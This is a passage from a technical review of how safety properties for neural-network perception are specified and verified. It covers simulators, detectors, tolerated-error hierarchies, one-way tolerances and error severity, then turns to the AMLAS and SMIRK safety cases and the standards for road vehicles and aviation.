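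*CAMUS*, by Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, proposes using a whole driving simulator in place of the decoder. A list of settings describes the scene, such as the number of pedestrians, their positions and the weather. The simulator turns the list into an image, and the property requires the perception network to recover the relevant settings within some tolerance. Another component uses those settings to decide how to drive. An analyst could verify perception once and check the driving rules separately for each country.

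The people who built the simulator defined "pedestrian" when they modelled its figures, so no one else has to define it in pixels. If they modelled no wheelchair users, the input set contains none, and the perception network can satisfy the property without ever having detected one. People can read the simulator's catalogue of figures, unlike a decoder's weights, so a road-safety expert could go through it and ask for missing figures to be added.

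Girard-Satabin and colleagues left the problem of describing a realistic simulator in logic to future work. In their test, a short script drew one-pixel obstacles in black-and-white pictures of at most 7 by 7 pixels. The network had to output "change direction" if an obstacle lay in the bottom half. One of four solvers proved this for the largest pictures in about seven minutes, and the other three ran out of time.

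Even this property needed some judgement, because a picture three pixels high has no exact bottom half. The published fragment of the property names pixels 5 to 8, counting from 0. If the count runs row by row, these are the bottom row and the right-hand pixel of the middle row.

### Detectors and plain-language requirements

An analyst can also keep real photographs and use a detector to mark the part that may change. In *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023) tested a network that classifies faces by gender. They required its answer to stay the same when skin or hair colour changed. The user chooses the detector, the kind of change and the condition on the output, and software writes a property for each photograph.

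One network outlined the face and hair in 8,417 photographs, and a small added network recoloured those areas. Three search methods found 437 photographs in which changing the skin colour altered the answer and 502 in which changing the hair colour did. The researchers didn't run a verifier, so the searches may have missed counterexamples in the remaining photographs.

Toledo and colleagues took the range of skin colours from a colour palette on a website, and they describe the values as estimates. They allowed any hair colour, including green. The website's author therefore helped define the input set of a fairness property, very likely without expecting to.

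Toledo and colleagues warn that an incorrect outline matters more for a proof than for a search. A search that starts from a wrong outline may produce a false alarm, which someone can inspect and dismiss, but a verifier gives "false guarantees". If the outline leaves out the forehead, the verifier considers only faces with a forehead in the old colour, so the proof doesn't cover a face that is evenly darker. They estimate that outlining all the photographs by hand would have taken about 500 person-days, while the software took less than half an hour. With that much time saved, few teams will check thousands of outlines.

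*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the user state a property in ordinary language instead of writing a formula, such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A language model extracts the object (the beak) and the action. An object detector then draws a box around the beak in a given photograph, and the user approves or rejects the box. If the user approves, software writes the query and an existing verifier runs it; otherwise, the result is "unknown".

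The paper's abstract claims that the translation "maintains high fidelity to user intent". The evidence supports this for the language step, where the two language models tested identified the right object in 85% to 98% of requests and the right action in 95% to 100%.

The evidence is much weaker for the step that locates the object. In the photographs of birds, the best single setting found the right region in 55% of cases and the worst in 23%. Elboher and colleagues also report 83%, but they count a success whenever at least one of four settings found the region. To reach 83% in practice, someone would have to compare up to four results and pick the right one. The researchers judged the results by hand and don't report how many requests the percentages are based on.

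The user's approval could catch many of these errors, because a box around the tail instead of the beak is much easier to notice in a photograph than in a file of pixel bounds. Of these methods, only this one has a person look at the marked region before every proof. But each property applies to one photograph, so 1,000 photographs need 1,000 approvals. Elboher and colleagues consider a large-scale user study beyond the scope of their work, so no one has measured how often people approve a wrong box, or whether they check less carefully after many approvals.

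The user also approves the box before the software writes the formula. Several things can go wrong after that, even if the box is perfect.

- The user asked for the bird to be classified correctly, but the formula requires only that the answer stay the same, and the bird classifier's answer is wrong about a quarter of the time.
- The language model has to choose one of nine actions, and "occlude" isn't among them. One example in its instructions translates cars that "are not clear" as adding noise, although a user might have meant fog or a dirty lens.
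- The language model returns an object and an action, but no amount. Somebody other than the user has to decide how much noise to add.

The last gap affects another of the paper's examples, that a credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50. In the credit experiments, the language model could return the attribute "age" and the action "change", but its answer had no field for the number 50.

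High fidelity is therefore a fair description of only the language model's part of the process. The remedy seems fairly simple: the software could describe the finished property to the user in words, including the amount of alteration and the required output, and show a few of the altered pictures it permits. A user who sees a beak under faint speckles will notice that this isn't what they meant by "occluded".

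### Who decides now?

None of these methods removes the judgement from the property. They move it to other people, and the analyst keeps some of the choices.

| Source of the definition | Who now decides what counts | What the analyst still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Specification network | the people who collect and label its training images, and those who train it | the required output |
| Classifier on internal values | the labellers, and the builders of the network under test | the forbidden outputs |
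| Activation pattern | the people who collect and label the training data, and the builders of the network under test | how many images must agree |
| Decoder | the people who collect the images that it imitates | the range of positions and the permitted error |
| Simulator | the simulator's authors | which settings to vary, and the tolerance |
| Object detector | the detector's builders and the labellers of its data | the detector, the range of change and the required output |
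| Plain-language request | the user, together with the builders of the language model and the detector | the amount of change, unless the software fixes it |

Data collectors gain the most influence and are probably the least aware of it. Someone who plans recording drives for a lane-keeping product may skip January because the test car needs servicing. If another team later trains a specification network on those recordings, the skipped month leaves snow out of the network's definition of a stop sign. The analyst sees only a short formula containing $g(x) = \text{yes}$, which doesn't show the omission.

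The methods differ in how easily an outsider could discover such a gap. An outsider can inspect a simulator's catalogue or a range of distances in metres directly. To find a gap in a specification network, they have to test it on photographs from another source, separately for snow, darkness and damaged signs, because an overall error rate can hide a failure in one of these conditions. The gap is hardest to find when the definition comes from the network under test, because a fault in that network can also distort the definition. Where possible, an analyst should take the definition from people and data that had no part in building the network.

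## Which mistakes may a property tolerate?

An analyst who has a definition of a stop sign must still decide which answers are acceptable when one is in view. Local robustness allows only one answer. The property fails whether a slight change to a picture of a dog makes the network answer "cat" or "truck", so a list of failed pictures doesn't show an engineer whether the network confuses similar animals or mistakes animals for vehicles.

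Stricter properties also take more computing time to verify. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that reads road signs. A verifier computes that, for all permitted changes to a picture, the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so either sign could have the higher score. To establish a single answer, the verifier must split the input set and calculate again, perhaps until it runs out of time. This extra computation is of little use if the robot reacts to both signs in much the same way.

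### Categories of tolerated errors

Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni (2024), in *Adversities in Abstract Interpretation*, proposed weaker forms of robustness that allow some error in a classifier's answer. The analyst specifies how much error is acceptable and models it as an abstraction, here by replacing exact classes with broader groups. A classifier may then be robust enough for "some kind of animal" without being robust for "dog".

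Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli arranged such groups in a hierarchy and connected it to the bounds that verifiers calculate. Exact classes are at the bottom, tolerated-error categories are above them, and the set $O$ of all classes is at the top. Let $W$ be the set of possible winners, meaning the answers that the verifier's bounds don't rule out, and let $C(W)$ be the smallest category that contains all of them. The network is "abstract safe" on the input set if

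$$C(W) \subsetneq O.$$

The symbol $\subsetneq$ means that $C(W)$ is part of $O$ but not all of it. In the traffic sign example, $W$ contains "stop" and "yield", and the smallest category that contains both is "critical safety signs". In this case, the verifier can finish without splitting anything.

The definition needs the strict subset sign, because every set of answers is a subset of $O$. The 2025 paper has $\subseteq$ instead, which would let every network pass. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the neighbouring definitions use the strict sign, as does the same definition in Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*.

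The formula also doesn't include the picture's true class. If a network classifies a picture of a 50 mph sign and every altered copy of it as "stop" or "yield", it passes, because all the possible winners are in the category of critical signs. As with local robustness, the analyst must therefore check that the network classifies the unaltered picture correctly. The true class is then one of the possible winners, so any category that contains all of them also contains the true class.

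Existing verifiers can process properties that tolerate some mistakes. If a property lets the network classify a picture of a dog as a cat, deer or horse, an input violates it when some other class scores at least as high as all four of the dog, cat, deer and horse classes. The query can express this using only comparisons, "and" and "or".

### An example with five outputs

Marzari and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small network with three inputs and five outputs. Outputs 2, 3 and 5 are safe, output 1 is tolerable and output 4 is unsafe. The hierarchy therefore has three levels:

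$$\{2,3,5\} \subset \{1,2,3,5\} \subset \{1,2,3,4,5\}.$$

The first two inputs range from 0 to 1. The table gives the bounds on each score for a narrow and a wide range of the third input.

| Output | Status | Score if the third input is 0.8 to 1 | Score if it is 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tolerable | 2.3 to 7.4 | 0.8 to 7.4 |
| 2 | safe | 7.8 to 14.7 | 3.5 to 15.5 |
| 3 | safe | 5.4 to 6.62 | 3.4 to 6.7 |
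| 4 | unsafe | −11 to −5.2 | −11 to −0.5 |
| 5 | safe | 7.8 to 17.4 | 3.2 to 18.2 |

The algorithm then takes three steps.

1. It discards every output whose highest possible score is no greater than the lowest possible score of some other output.
2. It finds the smallest category that contains all the remaining outputs.
3. If that category is the whole set of outputs, it has proved nothing yet, and the verifier has to split the input set or give up. Otherwise it reports the category.

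With the narrow range, outputs 2 and 5 always score at least 7.8. Outputs 1, 3 and 4 can't reach that, so only 2 and 5 can score highest, and the network is strictly safe. With the wide range, the highest lower bound is 3.5. Output 4 stays below it, so only outputs 1, 2, 3 and 5 can score highest. Output 1 is not in $\{2,3,5\}$, but all four are in $\{1,2,3,5\}$, so the network is abstract safe.

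Marzari and colleagues searched the input set piece by piece and found a small region in which the network chooses output 1, the tolerable answer. One such input, with all three values at 0, is easy to check by hand and gives the five scores 3.8, 3.5, 3.4, −2 and 3.2.

They then went back to the narrow range for the third input and widened the first one, to 0 to 1.8. The verdict was again abstract safe, and they concluded that changes to the first and third inputs affect safety equally. The weights in their drawing of the network lead to a different conclusion. If $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the values of the three neurons in the middle, which are never negative, then

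$$\text{score}_5 - \text{score}_1 = 0.5h_1 + 2h_2 + 0.9h_3 - 0.6,$$

and $h_3$ is the first input plus five times the third. The third input is at least 0.8, so $h_3$ is at least 4 and the difference is at least 3. Output 1 can't win anywhere in this input set. The network is strictly safe there, and the verdict was weaker only because the method bounds each score separately and so overlooks that the scores rise together.

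"Abstract safe" can therefore mean either that the network gives a wrong answer or that the verifier hasn't ruled one out. This also makes the new definition different from the one by Giacobazzi and colleagues, which concerns the answers a network actually gives over the input set rather than bounds on them.

The reason given for tolerating output 1 is also weak. Marzari and colleagues suggest that it might be only potentially unsafe "because it is quite unlikely to achieve". But how rare an output is does not determine how harmful it is, and tolerating an output because it is rare gives up the advantage that proofs have over testing.

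### Fifty small photographs

For a larger test, Marzari and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 50 problems from CIFAR-10, with a 100-second limit for each. They compared three levels of strictness. The strictest has ten categories, one for each class. The middle level has four: land vehicles (car, truck and horse), other vehicles (airplane and ship), mammals (cat, deer, dog and horse) and other animals (bird and frog). The widest has only vehicles and animals, and the horse again belongs to both.

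Each of the ten classes can be mistaken for any of the other nine, so there are 90 possible confusions. The table shows how many of them each level permits, and the results at ε = 2/255.

| Level | Confusions permitted | Strictly proved | Tolerated | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes | 0 | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| Four categories | 22 | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Vehicles and animals | 50 | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

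As the property is loosened from the strictest level to four categories and then to two (vehicles and animals), the number of proved or tolerated cases rises from 27 to 36 to 45. Refuted cases fall from 11 to 6 to 1, and timeouts from 12 to 8 to 4. At ε = 1/255, the verifier proved 46 cases at the strictest level and refuted the other four. Two of those four were tolerated with four categories, and all four were tolerated with two.

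The widest level permits 56% of all confusions, but the number of refuted cases falls by 91%, which suggests that the network's mistakes stay among similar classes more often than chance would explain. This is only weak evidence, because there were just 11 refuted cases to start with and some of them may be among the later timeouts.

Of the 18 cases tolerated at the widest level, between 6 and 11 were refuted at the strictest level, depending on how cases moved between the columns. For these, the verifier had found a wrong answer. The remaining 7 to 12 had timed out, and nobody knows whether they contain a wrong answer. Reporting the two groups separately would take one more column.

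### Wider categories can only improve the verdict

The rise from 27 to 45 was certain to go in that direction, whatever the network. Suppose an analyst replaces the acceptable output set $Y$ with a larger one, $Y'$. If the network satisfied the original property, then for every input $x$ in the input set

$$f(x) \in Y \quad\text{and}\quad Y \subseteq Y', \quad\text{so}\quad f(x) \in Y'.$$

Widening what a property accepts can remove counterexamples but never add any, because every counterexample to the wider property was already a counterexample to the narrower one. So a property that held before still holds, and one that failed may now hold.

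A team could use this tolerance to make a bad result look better. For the same network on these 50 problems, it could report either that 54% of cases passed or that 90% passed or were tolerable. If the team put all ten classes into one category, every network would pass, including one that answers "frog" to everything. The strict sign in the definition rules out a category of all ten classes but still allows a category of nine, which forbids only one answer.

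The fall in timeouts calls for the same caution. The verifier finishes more often because it has less to prove, so the fall only partly supports Marzari and colleagues' claim that their method scales better in practice.

Marzari and colleagues helpfully print the number of strictly proved cases, 27, in every row of the table. This number doesn't depend on the categories. A reader who saw only the last row's total of 45 couldn't tell how much of it came from the network and how much from the person who drew up the categories. Reporting the number of permitted confusions would also help, since it shows how far the requirement has been loosened.

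It also matters when the team chooses the categories. A team that groups cats with dogs because the car brakes for both could have written down that reason before training. If the team groups them because the latest counterexample was a dog that the network classified as a cat, the reason may still be good, but the team has an interest in believing that it is.

### Do the published categories hold up?

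A category is justified if the system around the network reacts acceptably whenever the network confuses two classes within that category. The CIFAR-10 categories are hard to judge by this standard because the network is not part of a larger system, so its mistakes have no consequences to compare. The categories mostly group classes by the ordinary meanings of their names.

The horse is the exception because it belongs to both mammals and land vehicles, presumably because people ride horses, though Marzari and colleagues don't explain the choice. Mistaking a horse for a truck is therefore tolerated. A car that made this mistake might pass the horse at a speed and distance suited to a truck and frighten it. At the widest level, the horse also shares a category with ships and airplanes, so even mistaking a horse for an airplane is tolerated. Keeping the horse out of the vehicle categories would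 have reduced the number of permitted confusions from 22 to 18 at the middle level and from 50 to 42 at the widest.

Marzari and colleagues infer from the results at ε = 1/255 that the network reliably distinguishes animals from vehicles. The property's treatment of horses also weakens this conclusion, because the property doesn't require the network to make that distinction for pictures of horses and permits the answer "horse" for pictures of vehicles.

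Overlapping categories can even make the verdict depend on how the verifier works. Suppose the possible winners for a picture are horse, dog and truck. No category contains all three, so the picture fails. But if the verifier splits the input set and finds only horse and dog in one part and only horse and truck in the other, each part passes when judged alone. An analyst can prevent this by fixing the acceptable answers for each true class in advance.

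The category of critical signs has a different problem, which is that it permits confusion between two signs in both directions, even when one direction is more dangerous. Reading a yield sign as a stop sign makes the car stop unnecessarily, which is a nuisance and occasionally causes a rear-end collision. Reading a stop sign as a yield sign may let the car roll into a junction where the driver on the main road can't see it coming.

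For the robot that follows a person around a house, the tolerances are speed limits set by hand. Marzari lists them for all three situations, using negative speeds for backward motion.

| Situation | Safe movement | Tolerable movement |
|---|---|---|
| Person approaches from the front | speed −0.4 or below, turning at 0 to 0.1 | speed −0.4 or below, any turning |
| Person walks away | speed 0.4 or above, turning at 0 to 0.1 | speed 0 or above, any turning |
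| Person approaches from behind | speed 0 or above, turning at 0.1 or more | speed −0.4 or above, any turning |

The first row sets the same reversing speed for tolerable movements as for safe ones, so it is stricter than the written description, which tolerates backing away slowly. The limits for a person approaching from behind are more worrying. The robot is supposed to turn to avoid a collision, but the tolerable movements include reversing at 0.4 without turning, which would take it straight towards the person.

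The researchers combined the three situations with three kinds of image damage: a bright patch, noise over the whole image and a patch of dead pixels. Of the nine combinations, four were safe, four were tolerable and one was unsafe. All three results were safe in the situation with the person behind, so the loose limit made no difference there. The unsafe result came from dead pixels while the person approached from the front. A pass-or-fail check would have listed it with the four tolerable results as five equal failures, so the extra level helps in deciding what to fix first. Marzari and colleagues also rank the kinds of damage, but the extra level is less useful for that because the patch of dead pixels covered four times the area of the bright one.

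### What a cautious fallback has to guarantee

Marzari and colleagues answer the objection about stop signs by arguing that a stop sign misclassified as a yield sign is still placed in the category of critical signs. The system can use that category to slow down and stop, even if the sign is actually a yield sign. A pass-or-fail verifier would report only that the network isn't robust, which doesn't help anyone decide what the robot should do.

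This is a sensible way to design a robot, but the robot's safety now depends on the fallback. The verifier hasn't checked the fallback, so someone has to show separately that it works.

The fallback needs a trigger. During verification, the analyst knows that the picture shows a stop sign, but on the road the car has only the network's answer, "yield", which looks the same whether it is right or wrong. To be safe, the car must stop every time the network answers "yield". It then treats both signs alike, so the team might as well merge them into one class and train a simpler network.

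A network that reports its uncertainty might avoid this. *H2EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, 2026) describes a classifier that reports uncertainty separately at each level of a hierarchy. In the paper's illustration, uncertainty is fairly low for an aircraft's manufacturer, higher for its family and very high for its exact variant. A sign reader built this way could report low uncertainty that a sign is critical but high uncertainty about which critical sign it is, and the car would stop only then. However, the network learns these uncertainty values from data, and Liu and Zhuang don't present their breakdown by level as a calibrated estimate of the gaps in what the network has learned. A stop sign misclassified as a yield sign with low uncertainty wouldn't trigger this stop. The analyst would need a further property requiring the reported uncertainty to exceed the limit that triggers the stop whenever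 a permitted change makes the network classify a stop sign as a yield sign.

The fallback's action also has to be acceptable for every class in the category. Stopping is legal at both kinds of sign, but it is much harder to find one action that suits cars, trucks and horses. Passing slowly and with plenty of room is right for a horse and harmless for a parked truck, but doing this for every truck on a motorway would be hazardous. If no single action suits all members, the category is too wide for that system.

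Finally, the action has to come in time. A car at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, that reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs

$$14 \times 0.5 + \frac{14^2}{2 \times 4} = 7 + 24.5 = 31.5 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide is about 24 pixels wide at that distance. A proof that covers only pictures in which the sign is 64 pixels wide is about a car less than 12 metres away, which can no longer stop in time. So the fallback also determines which pictures belong in the input set.

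### Tolerating a confusion in one direction only

If the car has no such fallback, the analyst can tolerate the harmless confusion and forbid the dangerous one. To do this, they need a table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer, rather than a set of categories.

| True sign | Answer "stop" | Answer "yield" | Answer "50 mph" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | correct | forbidden | forbidden |
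| Yield | tolerated | correct | forbidden |
| 50 mph | forbidden | forbidden | correct |

Each row is a set of acceptable outputs. For a picture of a yield sign the set is {stop, yield}, and for a stop sign it is {stop}. Suppose the verifier again finds that the network could output either "stop" or "yield". If the picture shows a yield sign, the property holds and the verifier is done. If it shows a stop sign, the verifier has to keep splitting until it has excluded "yield" or found a counterexample, so the computing time is spent on the mistake that could hurt someone.

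The entries should follow from what the car does. Let $a(j)$ be the car's action when the network answers $j$, and let $D_t$ be the set of acceptable actions when the true class is $t$. The acceptable answers for class $t$ are then

$$Y_t = \{\, j : a(j) \in D_t \,\}.$$

A car may either stop or give way at a yield sign, but it must stop at a stop sign. If the car gives way whenever the network answers "yield", that answer is unacceptable for a stop sign, so the entry in the first row is "forbidden". If the team installs the fallback and the car always stops at "yield", the answer becomes acceptable and the entry changes to "tolerated". This change is legitimate because the car now behaves differently. If the team changed only the entry, the car would still give way at stop signs that the network misreads as yield signs.

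The formula also shows when to withdraw a tolerance. Suppose passengers complain about needless stops, and a software update makes the car give way at "yield" again. The network is unchanged and every old proof is still mathematically valid, but the first row of the table is wrong until somebody changes it back to "forbidden". The table therefore has to be kept with the driving software as well as the network.

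One-way tolerances are probably common on the road. Reading a speed limit of 50 as 30 slows the car down, while reading 30 as 50 may make it pass a school too fast. Mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian makes the car brake unnecessarily, which is safer than failing to brake for a pedestrian it mistook for a shadow. But some mistakes that slow the car are also intolerable. In the table above, reading a 50 mph sign as "stop" is forbidden because a car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind.

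The drawback is the number of decisions. The 43 classes of German traffic signs in the verification contest allow 1,806 confusions, since each sign can be taken for any of 42 others. Nobody will consider each one carefully. But if the 43 signs call for only ten different reactions, the formula leaves 90 pairs of reactions to consider, and an engineer can forbid them all by default and justify the exceptions. A few categories are quicker to write and review, and they suit cases where the danger is the same in both directions, such as two warning signs that the car treats alike.

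### How bad is an error?

Deciding which mistakes to tolerate requires some idea of how serious each one is. The usual measure in image classification comes from a taxonomy, a tree of concepts such as the one biologists use for species or the one in the dictionary database WordNet. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) measures the severity of a mistake by how far up the tree the first concept covering both the true and the predicted class is. In a taxonomy that groups oaks and pines as trees, mistaking an oak for a pine is less serious than mistaking it for a rose.

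Garg and colleagues motivate this with a self-driving car. They write that confusing a car with a truck is less severe than mistaking a pedestrian for road, which could end in catastrophe. They are right, but the danger comes from what the car does next, which a taxonomy doesn't record. Taxonomic distance and danger rank these two mistakes the same way, but they rank others differently.

| Confusion | In a taxonomy | On the road |
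|---|---|---|
| Car taken for a truck | close | usually minor |
| Red light taken for green | close, since both are traffic lights | the car may enter a junction against cross traffic |
| Green light taken for red | equally close | the car stops needlessly |
| Child taken for a dog | further apart | minor, if the car brakes for both |

Red and green traffic lights differ only at the lowest level of any sensible taxonomy, and the distance between them is the same whether red is mistaken for green or green for red. An analyst who used the taxonomy to decide which errors to tolerate would put the two lights in one group, so the property would allow a network to classify a red light as green.

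Taxonomic severity is nevertheless easy to get because the trees already exist, and researchers still use it. Liu and Zhuang tested their classifier on skin lesions and aircraft. At about the same accuracy on the exact class, its mistakes stayed within the correct broad category 19% more often. The value of that result depends on the tree. If the first branches of a medical tree separate benign from malignant lesions, staying in the right branch matters a great deal to the patient, while naming the right manufacturer for the wrong aircraft matters much less.

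Mean severity can also mislead, because Garg and colleagues calculate it only over the pictures that a network gets wrong. A network with ten mistakes at distance 4 has a mean severity of 4. If it makes ten more mistakes at distance 1, the mean falls to 2.5, although the network is now wrong twice as often. Garg and colleagues also report the error rate, partly because an earlier method had reduced severity but increased the number of errors.

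A measure based on collisions would start from the situations in which a confusion happens. For a true class $t$ and an answer $j$, the cost could be

$$c(t, j) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid t) \cdot P(\text{collision} \mid s, a(j)) \cdot H(s, a(j)),$$

where $s$ runs over traffic situations in which $t$ appears, $a(j)$ is again the car's action, and $H$ is the expected harm if the collision happens. The terms for a stop sign would include how often there is cross traffic, how well the car can see it, and the speed of impact. This cost generally differs between $c(\text{stop}, \text{yield})$ and $c(\text{yield}, \text{stop})$, so it can justify a one-way tolerance. It takes far more work than looking up a tree, and the harm for rare situations will be uncertain. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two still beats a tree that puts red and green lights side by side.

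Conditional risk minimization, an existing technique that Garg and colleagues describe, uses such costs. It takes a network's probabilities and picks the answer with the lowest expected cost. The researchers they cite used taxonomic distances as the costs, but a team could use costs based on collisions instead. Suppose a network gives "yield" a probability of 0.7 and "stop" 0.3, and an engineer judges that missing a stop sign is ten times as bad as stopping without need. The expected cost of answering "yield" is then $0.3 \times 10 = 3$, and that of answering "stop" is $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$. With equal costs the system would answer "yield", which is more likely, but with these costs it should answer "stop". The verifier would have to check the network together with this step, because the step can change the answer.

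A low mean severity is not a safety property. If a network makes 99 mistakes at distance 1 and one at distance 5, its mean severity is only 1.04, even if the mistake at distance 5 is a pedestrian taken for road. Averages are useful for choosing between two networks, but a guarantee requires a table of permitted and forbidden answers, so the analyst has to choose the severity above which a confusion is forbidden. That limit also depends on the road, since a needless stop does little harm in a quiet street but may kill people on a motorway.

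## What do standards and regulators decide, and what do they leave to the developer?

Standards and guidance for machine learning in vehicles mostly prescribe the steps a developer follows to set limits, such as which classes a network must not confuse or how far away a detector must find people. Laws set an overall level of safety in words, and developers choose most of the specific numbers.

### The steps from a road to a requirement

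*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in detail. AMLAS is voluntary guidance from the University of York. Developers use it to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer who uses AMLAS has to take these main steps.

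1. Describe the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work.
2. Analyse the hazards, including how a wrong output from the network could lead to harm.
3. Write safety requirements for the whole system, with a limit on acceptable risk.
4. Allocate some of these requirements to the network, allowing for other components or people who could catch its errors.
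5. Turn the allocated requirements into measurable ones on the network's performance and robustness, and derive requirements on the data from those.
6. Check the trained network against every requirement, and keep records that link each requirement to its origin and its evidence.

Hawkins and colleagues expect the acceptable risk, an input to this process, to come from domain experts or regulations. They suggest setting it by comparing the system with an existing one, consulting existing standards, or asking stakeholders, whose opinions may rest on personal experience.

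AMLAS also requires developers who use formal verification to justify in writing that the formal property sufficiently represents the safety requirement in the operating environment. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a network's tolerance of pixel changes below 0.06 around one image reveals little about how it performs in rain. An analyst who offered local robustness as evidence would have to explain what ε, the limit on pixel changes, corresponds to on the road.

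### A pedestrian at a crossing

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) worked through these steps for a self-driving car that must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. Their operational design domain is British roads in daylight and variable weather. They assume that people cross only at the crossing, so their requirements don't cover anyone who crosses elsewhere.

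From 50 metres away, the detector must find everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it, because the car needs 50 metres to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. It may miss each person in at most one of five images, because the component that receives the detections ignores changes that last for a single image. It must locate people to within 50 centimetres, based on an assessment that this leaves enough margin.

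Since the reasons are in print, a reader can check them. Gauerhof and colleagues assume braking that takes 20 km/h off the car's speed every second, or 5.56 metres per second squared. From 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the car then needs

$$\frac{16.7^2}{2 \times 5.56} \approx 25 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, which is half the stated distance. At half that braking rate it would need 50 metres. So if the braking rate is right, the detector has 25 metres to spare, or 1.5 seconds. If the distance is right and the rate is wrong, it has no time to spare at all. A reviewer who saw only "50 metres" could not have raised the question.

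### The same requirement in a finished system

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a complete system and published its code, data and safety case. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They deliberately kept its operational design domain small: rural single-lane roads, clear days with the sun overhead, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

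All the project partners met in a workshop and identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for no reason. Either could kill someone, but the driver can still brake when SMIRK misses a pedestrian and can't prevent it from braking needlessly. Because this judgement depends on having a driver, the same rate of missed pedestrians would be harder to defend in a driverless car.

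The table shows the main requirements on pedestrian recognition, with the results on test data that the developers had not used.

| Requirement | Where the number came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of at least 93% within 80 m | an example in AMLAS, then trials | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | inspired by earlier research | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m | inspired by earlier research | 0.015% |
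| No more than one miss in 99% of five-image sequences | adapted from the crossing | 97.7% |
| Position correct to within 50 cm | adapted from the crossing | largest error 12.8 cm |

The 93% figure has a history like that of 8/255. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues use it in an example performance requirement. They state that their examples are only for clarification, and they give no reason for the number. Borg and colleagues adopted it and confirmed that SMIRK could reach it, which shows that the requirement is achievable but not that it is sufficient.

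The 0.1% limit is also less strict than it sounds. At ten images per second, it allows one false detection for every 100 seconds of images. SMIRK checks for a pedestrian only when the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, so false braking would be much rarer than that on an empty road, but it might not be on a road lined with objects the radar detects.

The fourth row fails the written requirement, although Borg and colleagues count it as a pass. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but their table of test results uses a limit of 3%, and the measured value was 2.3%. SMIRK's documents include a detailed table linking the requirements on the network to requirements on the data, but such links don't show that a threshold changed between the specification and the test.

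The averages also don't show which pedestrians SMIRK missed. SMIRK includes a "safety cage", an autoencoder that rejects images unlike the training data so that the car doesn't brake for cones or boxes. Within 50 metres, the detector alone missed a pedestrian in 165 images. Adding the safety cage raised this to 2,927, a miss rate still well below the 7% limit. About 92% of the additional misses were of one figure, a male road worker. With the cage, SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of his images and the woman in the same test data in 0.13% of hers. The training images contained no road worker, which may be why the cage rejected him.

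One of SMIRK's requirements is to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, but it has no numerical target. The team checked whether its data was balanced by gender and age, but neither check would reveal a problem with pedestrians in work clothes.

In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time but hit the pedestrian twice. Both of these encounters met the top-level requirement, which is to start braking when a collision is imminent. In one of them, the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. The pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, but that still left about a second. Hard braking should cut the car's speed by roughly 8 metres per second in that time. Someone would have had to explain this result if the requirement had been about the speed of impact.

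### What the standards fix

Borg and colleagues also followed a draft of ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published later in 2022. It deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera system performs poorly in some lighting. The developer identifies such hazards, looks for the conditions that trigger them, changes the system, tests known dangerous scenarios and searches for unknown ones. To end the process, the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is small enough.

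ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. Research on local robustness grew largely out of such attacks, so a robustness proof is relevant to this standard only if the analyst can connect the input changes it permits to something that happens without an attacker, such as sensor noise. In 2024, ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, which specifically covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

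| Document | What it fixes | What the developer decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | a process for finding and reducing risks | what evidence to collect and how to argue that it is enough | published in 2022 |
| AMLAS | the steps, 34 documents and written justifications | the thresholds, unless a regulator sets them | voluntary guidance |
| UN regulation on automated driving | at least the safety of a competent and careful driver, a safety management system and a safety case | the claims and evidence in the safety case | draft in June 2026 |
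| UK Statement of Safety Principles | the same level of safety and ten principles | how to show that a vehicle meets them | draft, consultation closed in September 2026 |

Aviation has no finished counterpart. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own initiative to supplement the conventional safety standards. Separately, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due six months later, so the first applicants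 may have to interpret the standard without them.

### "Careful and competent"

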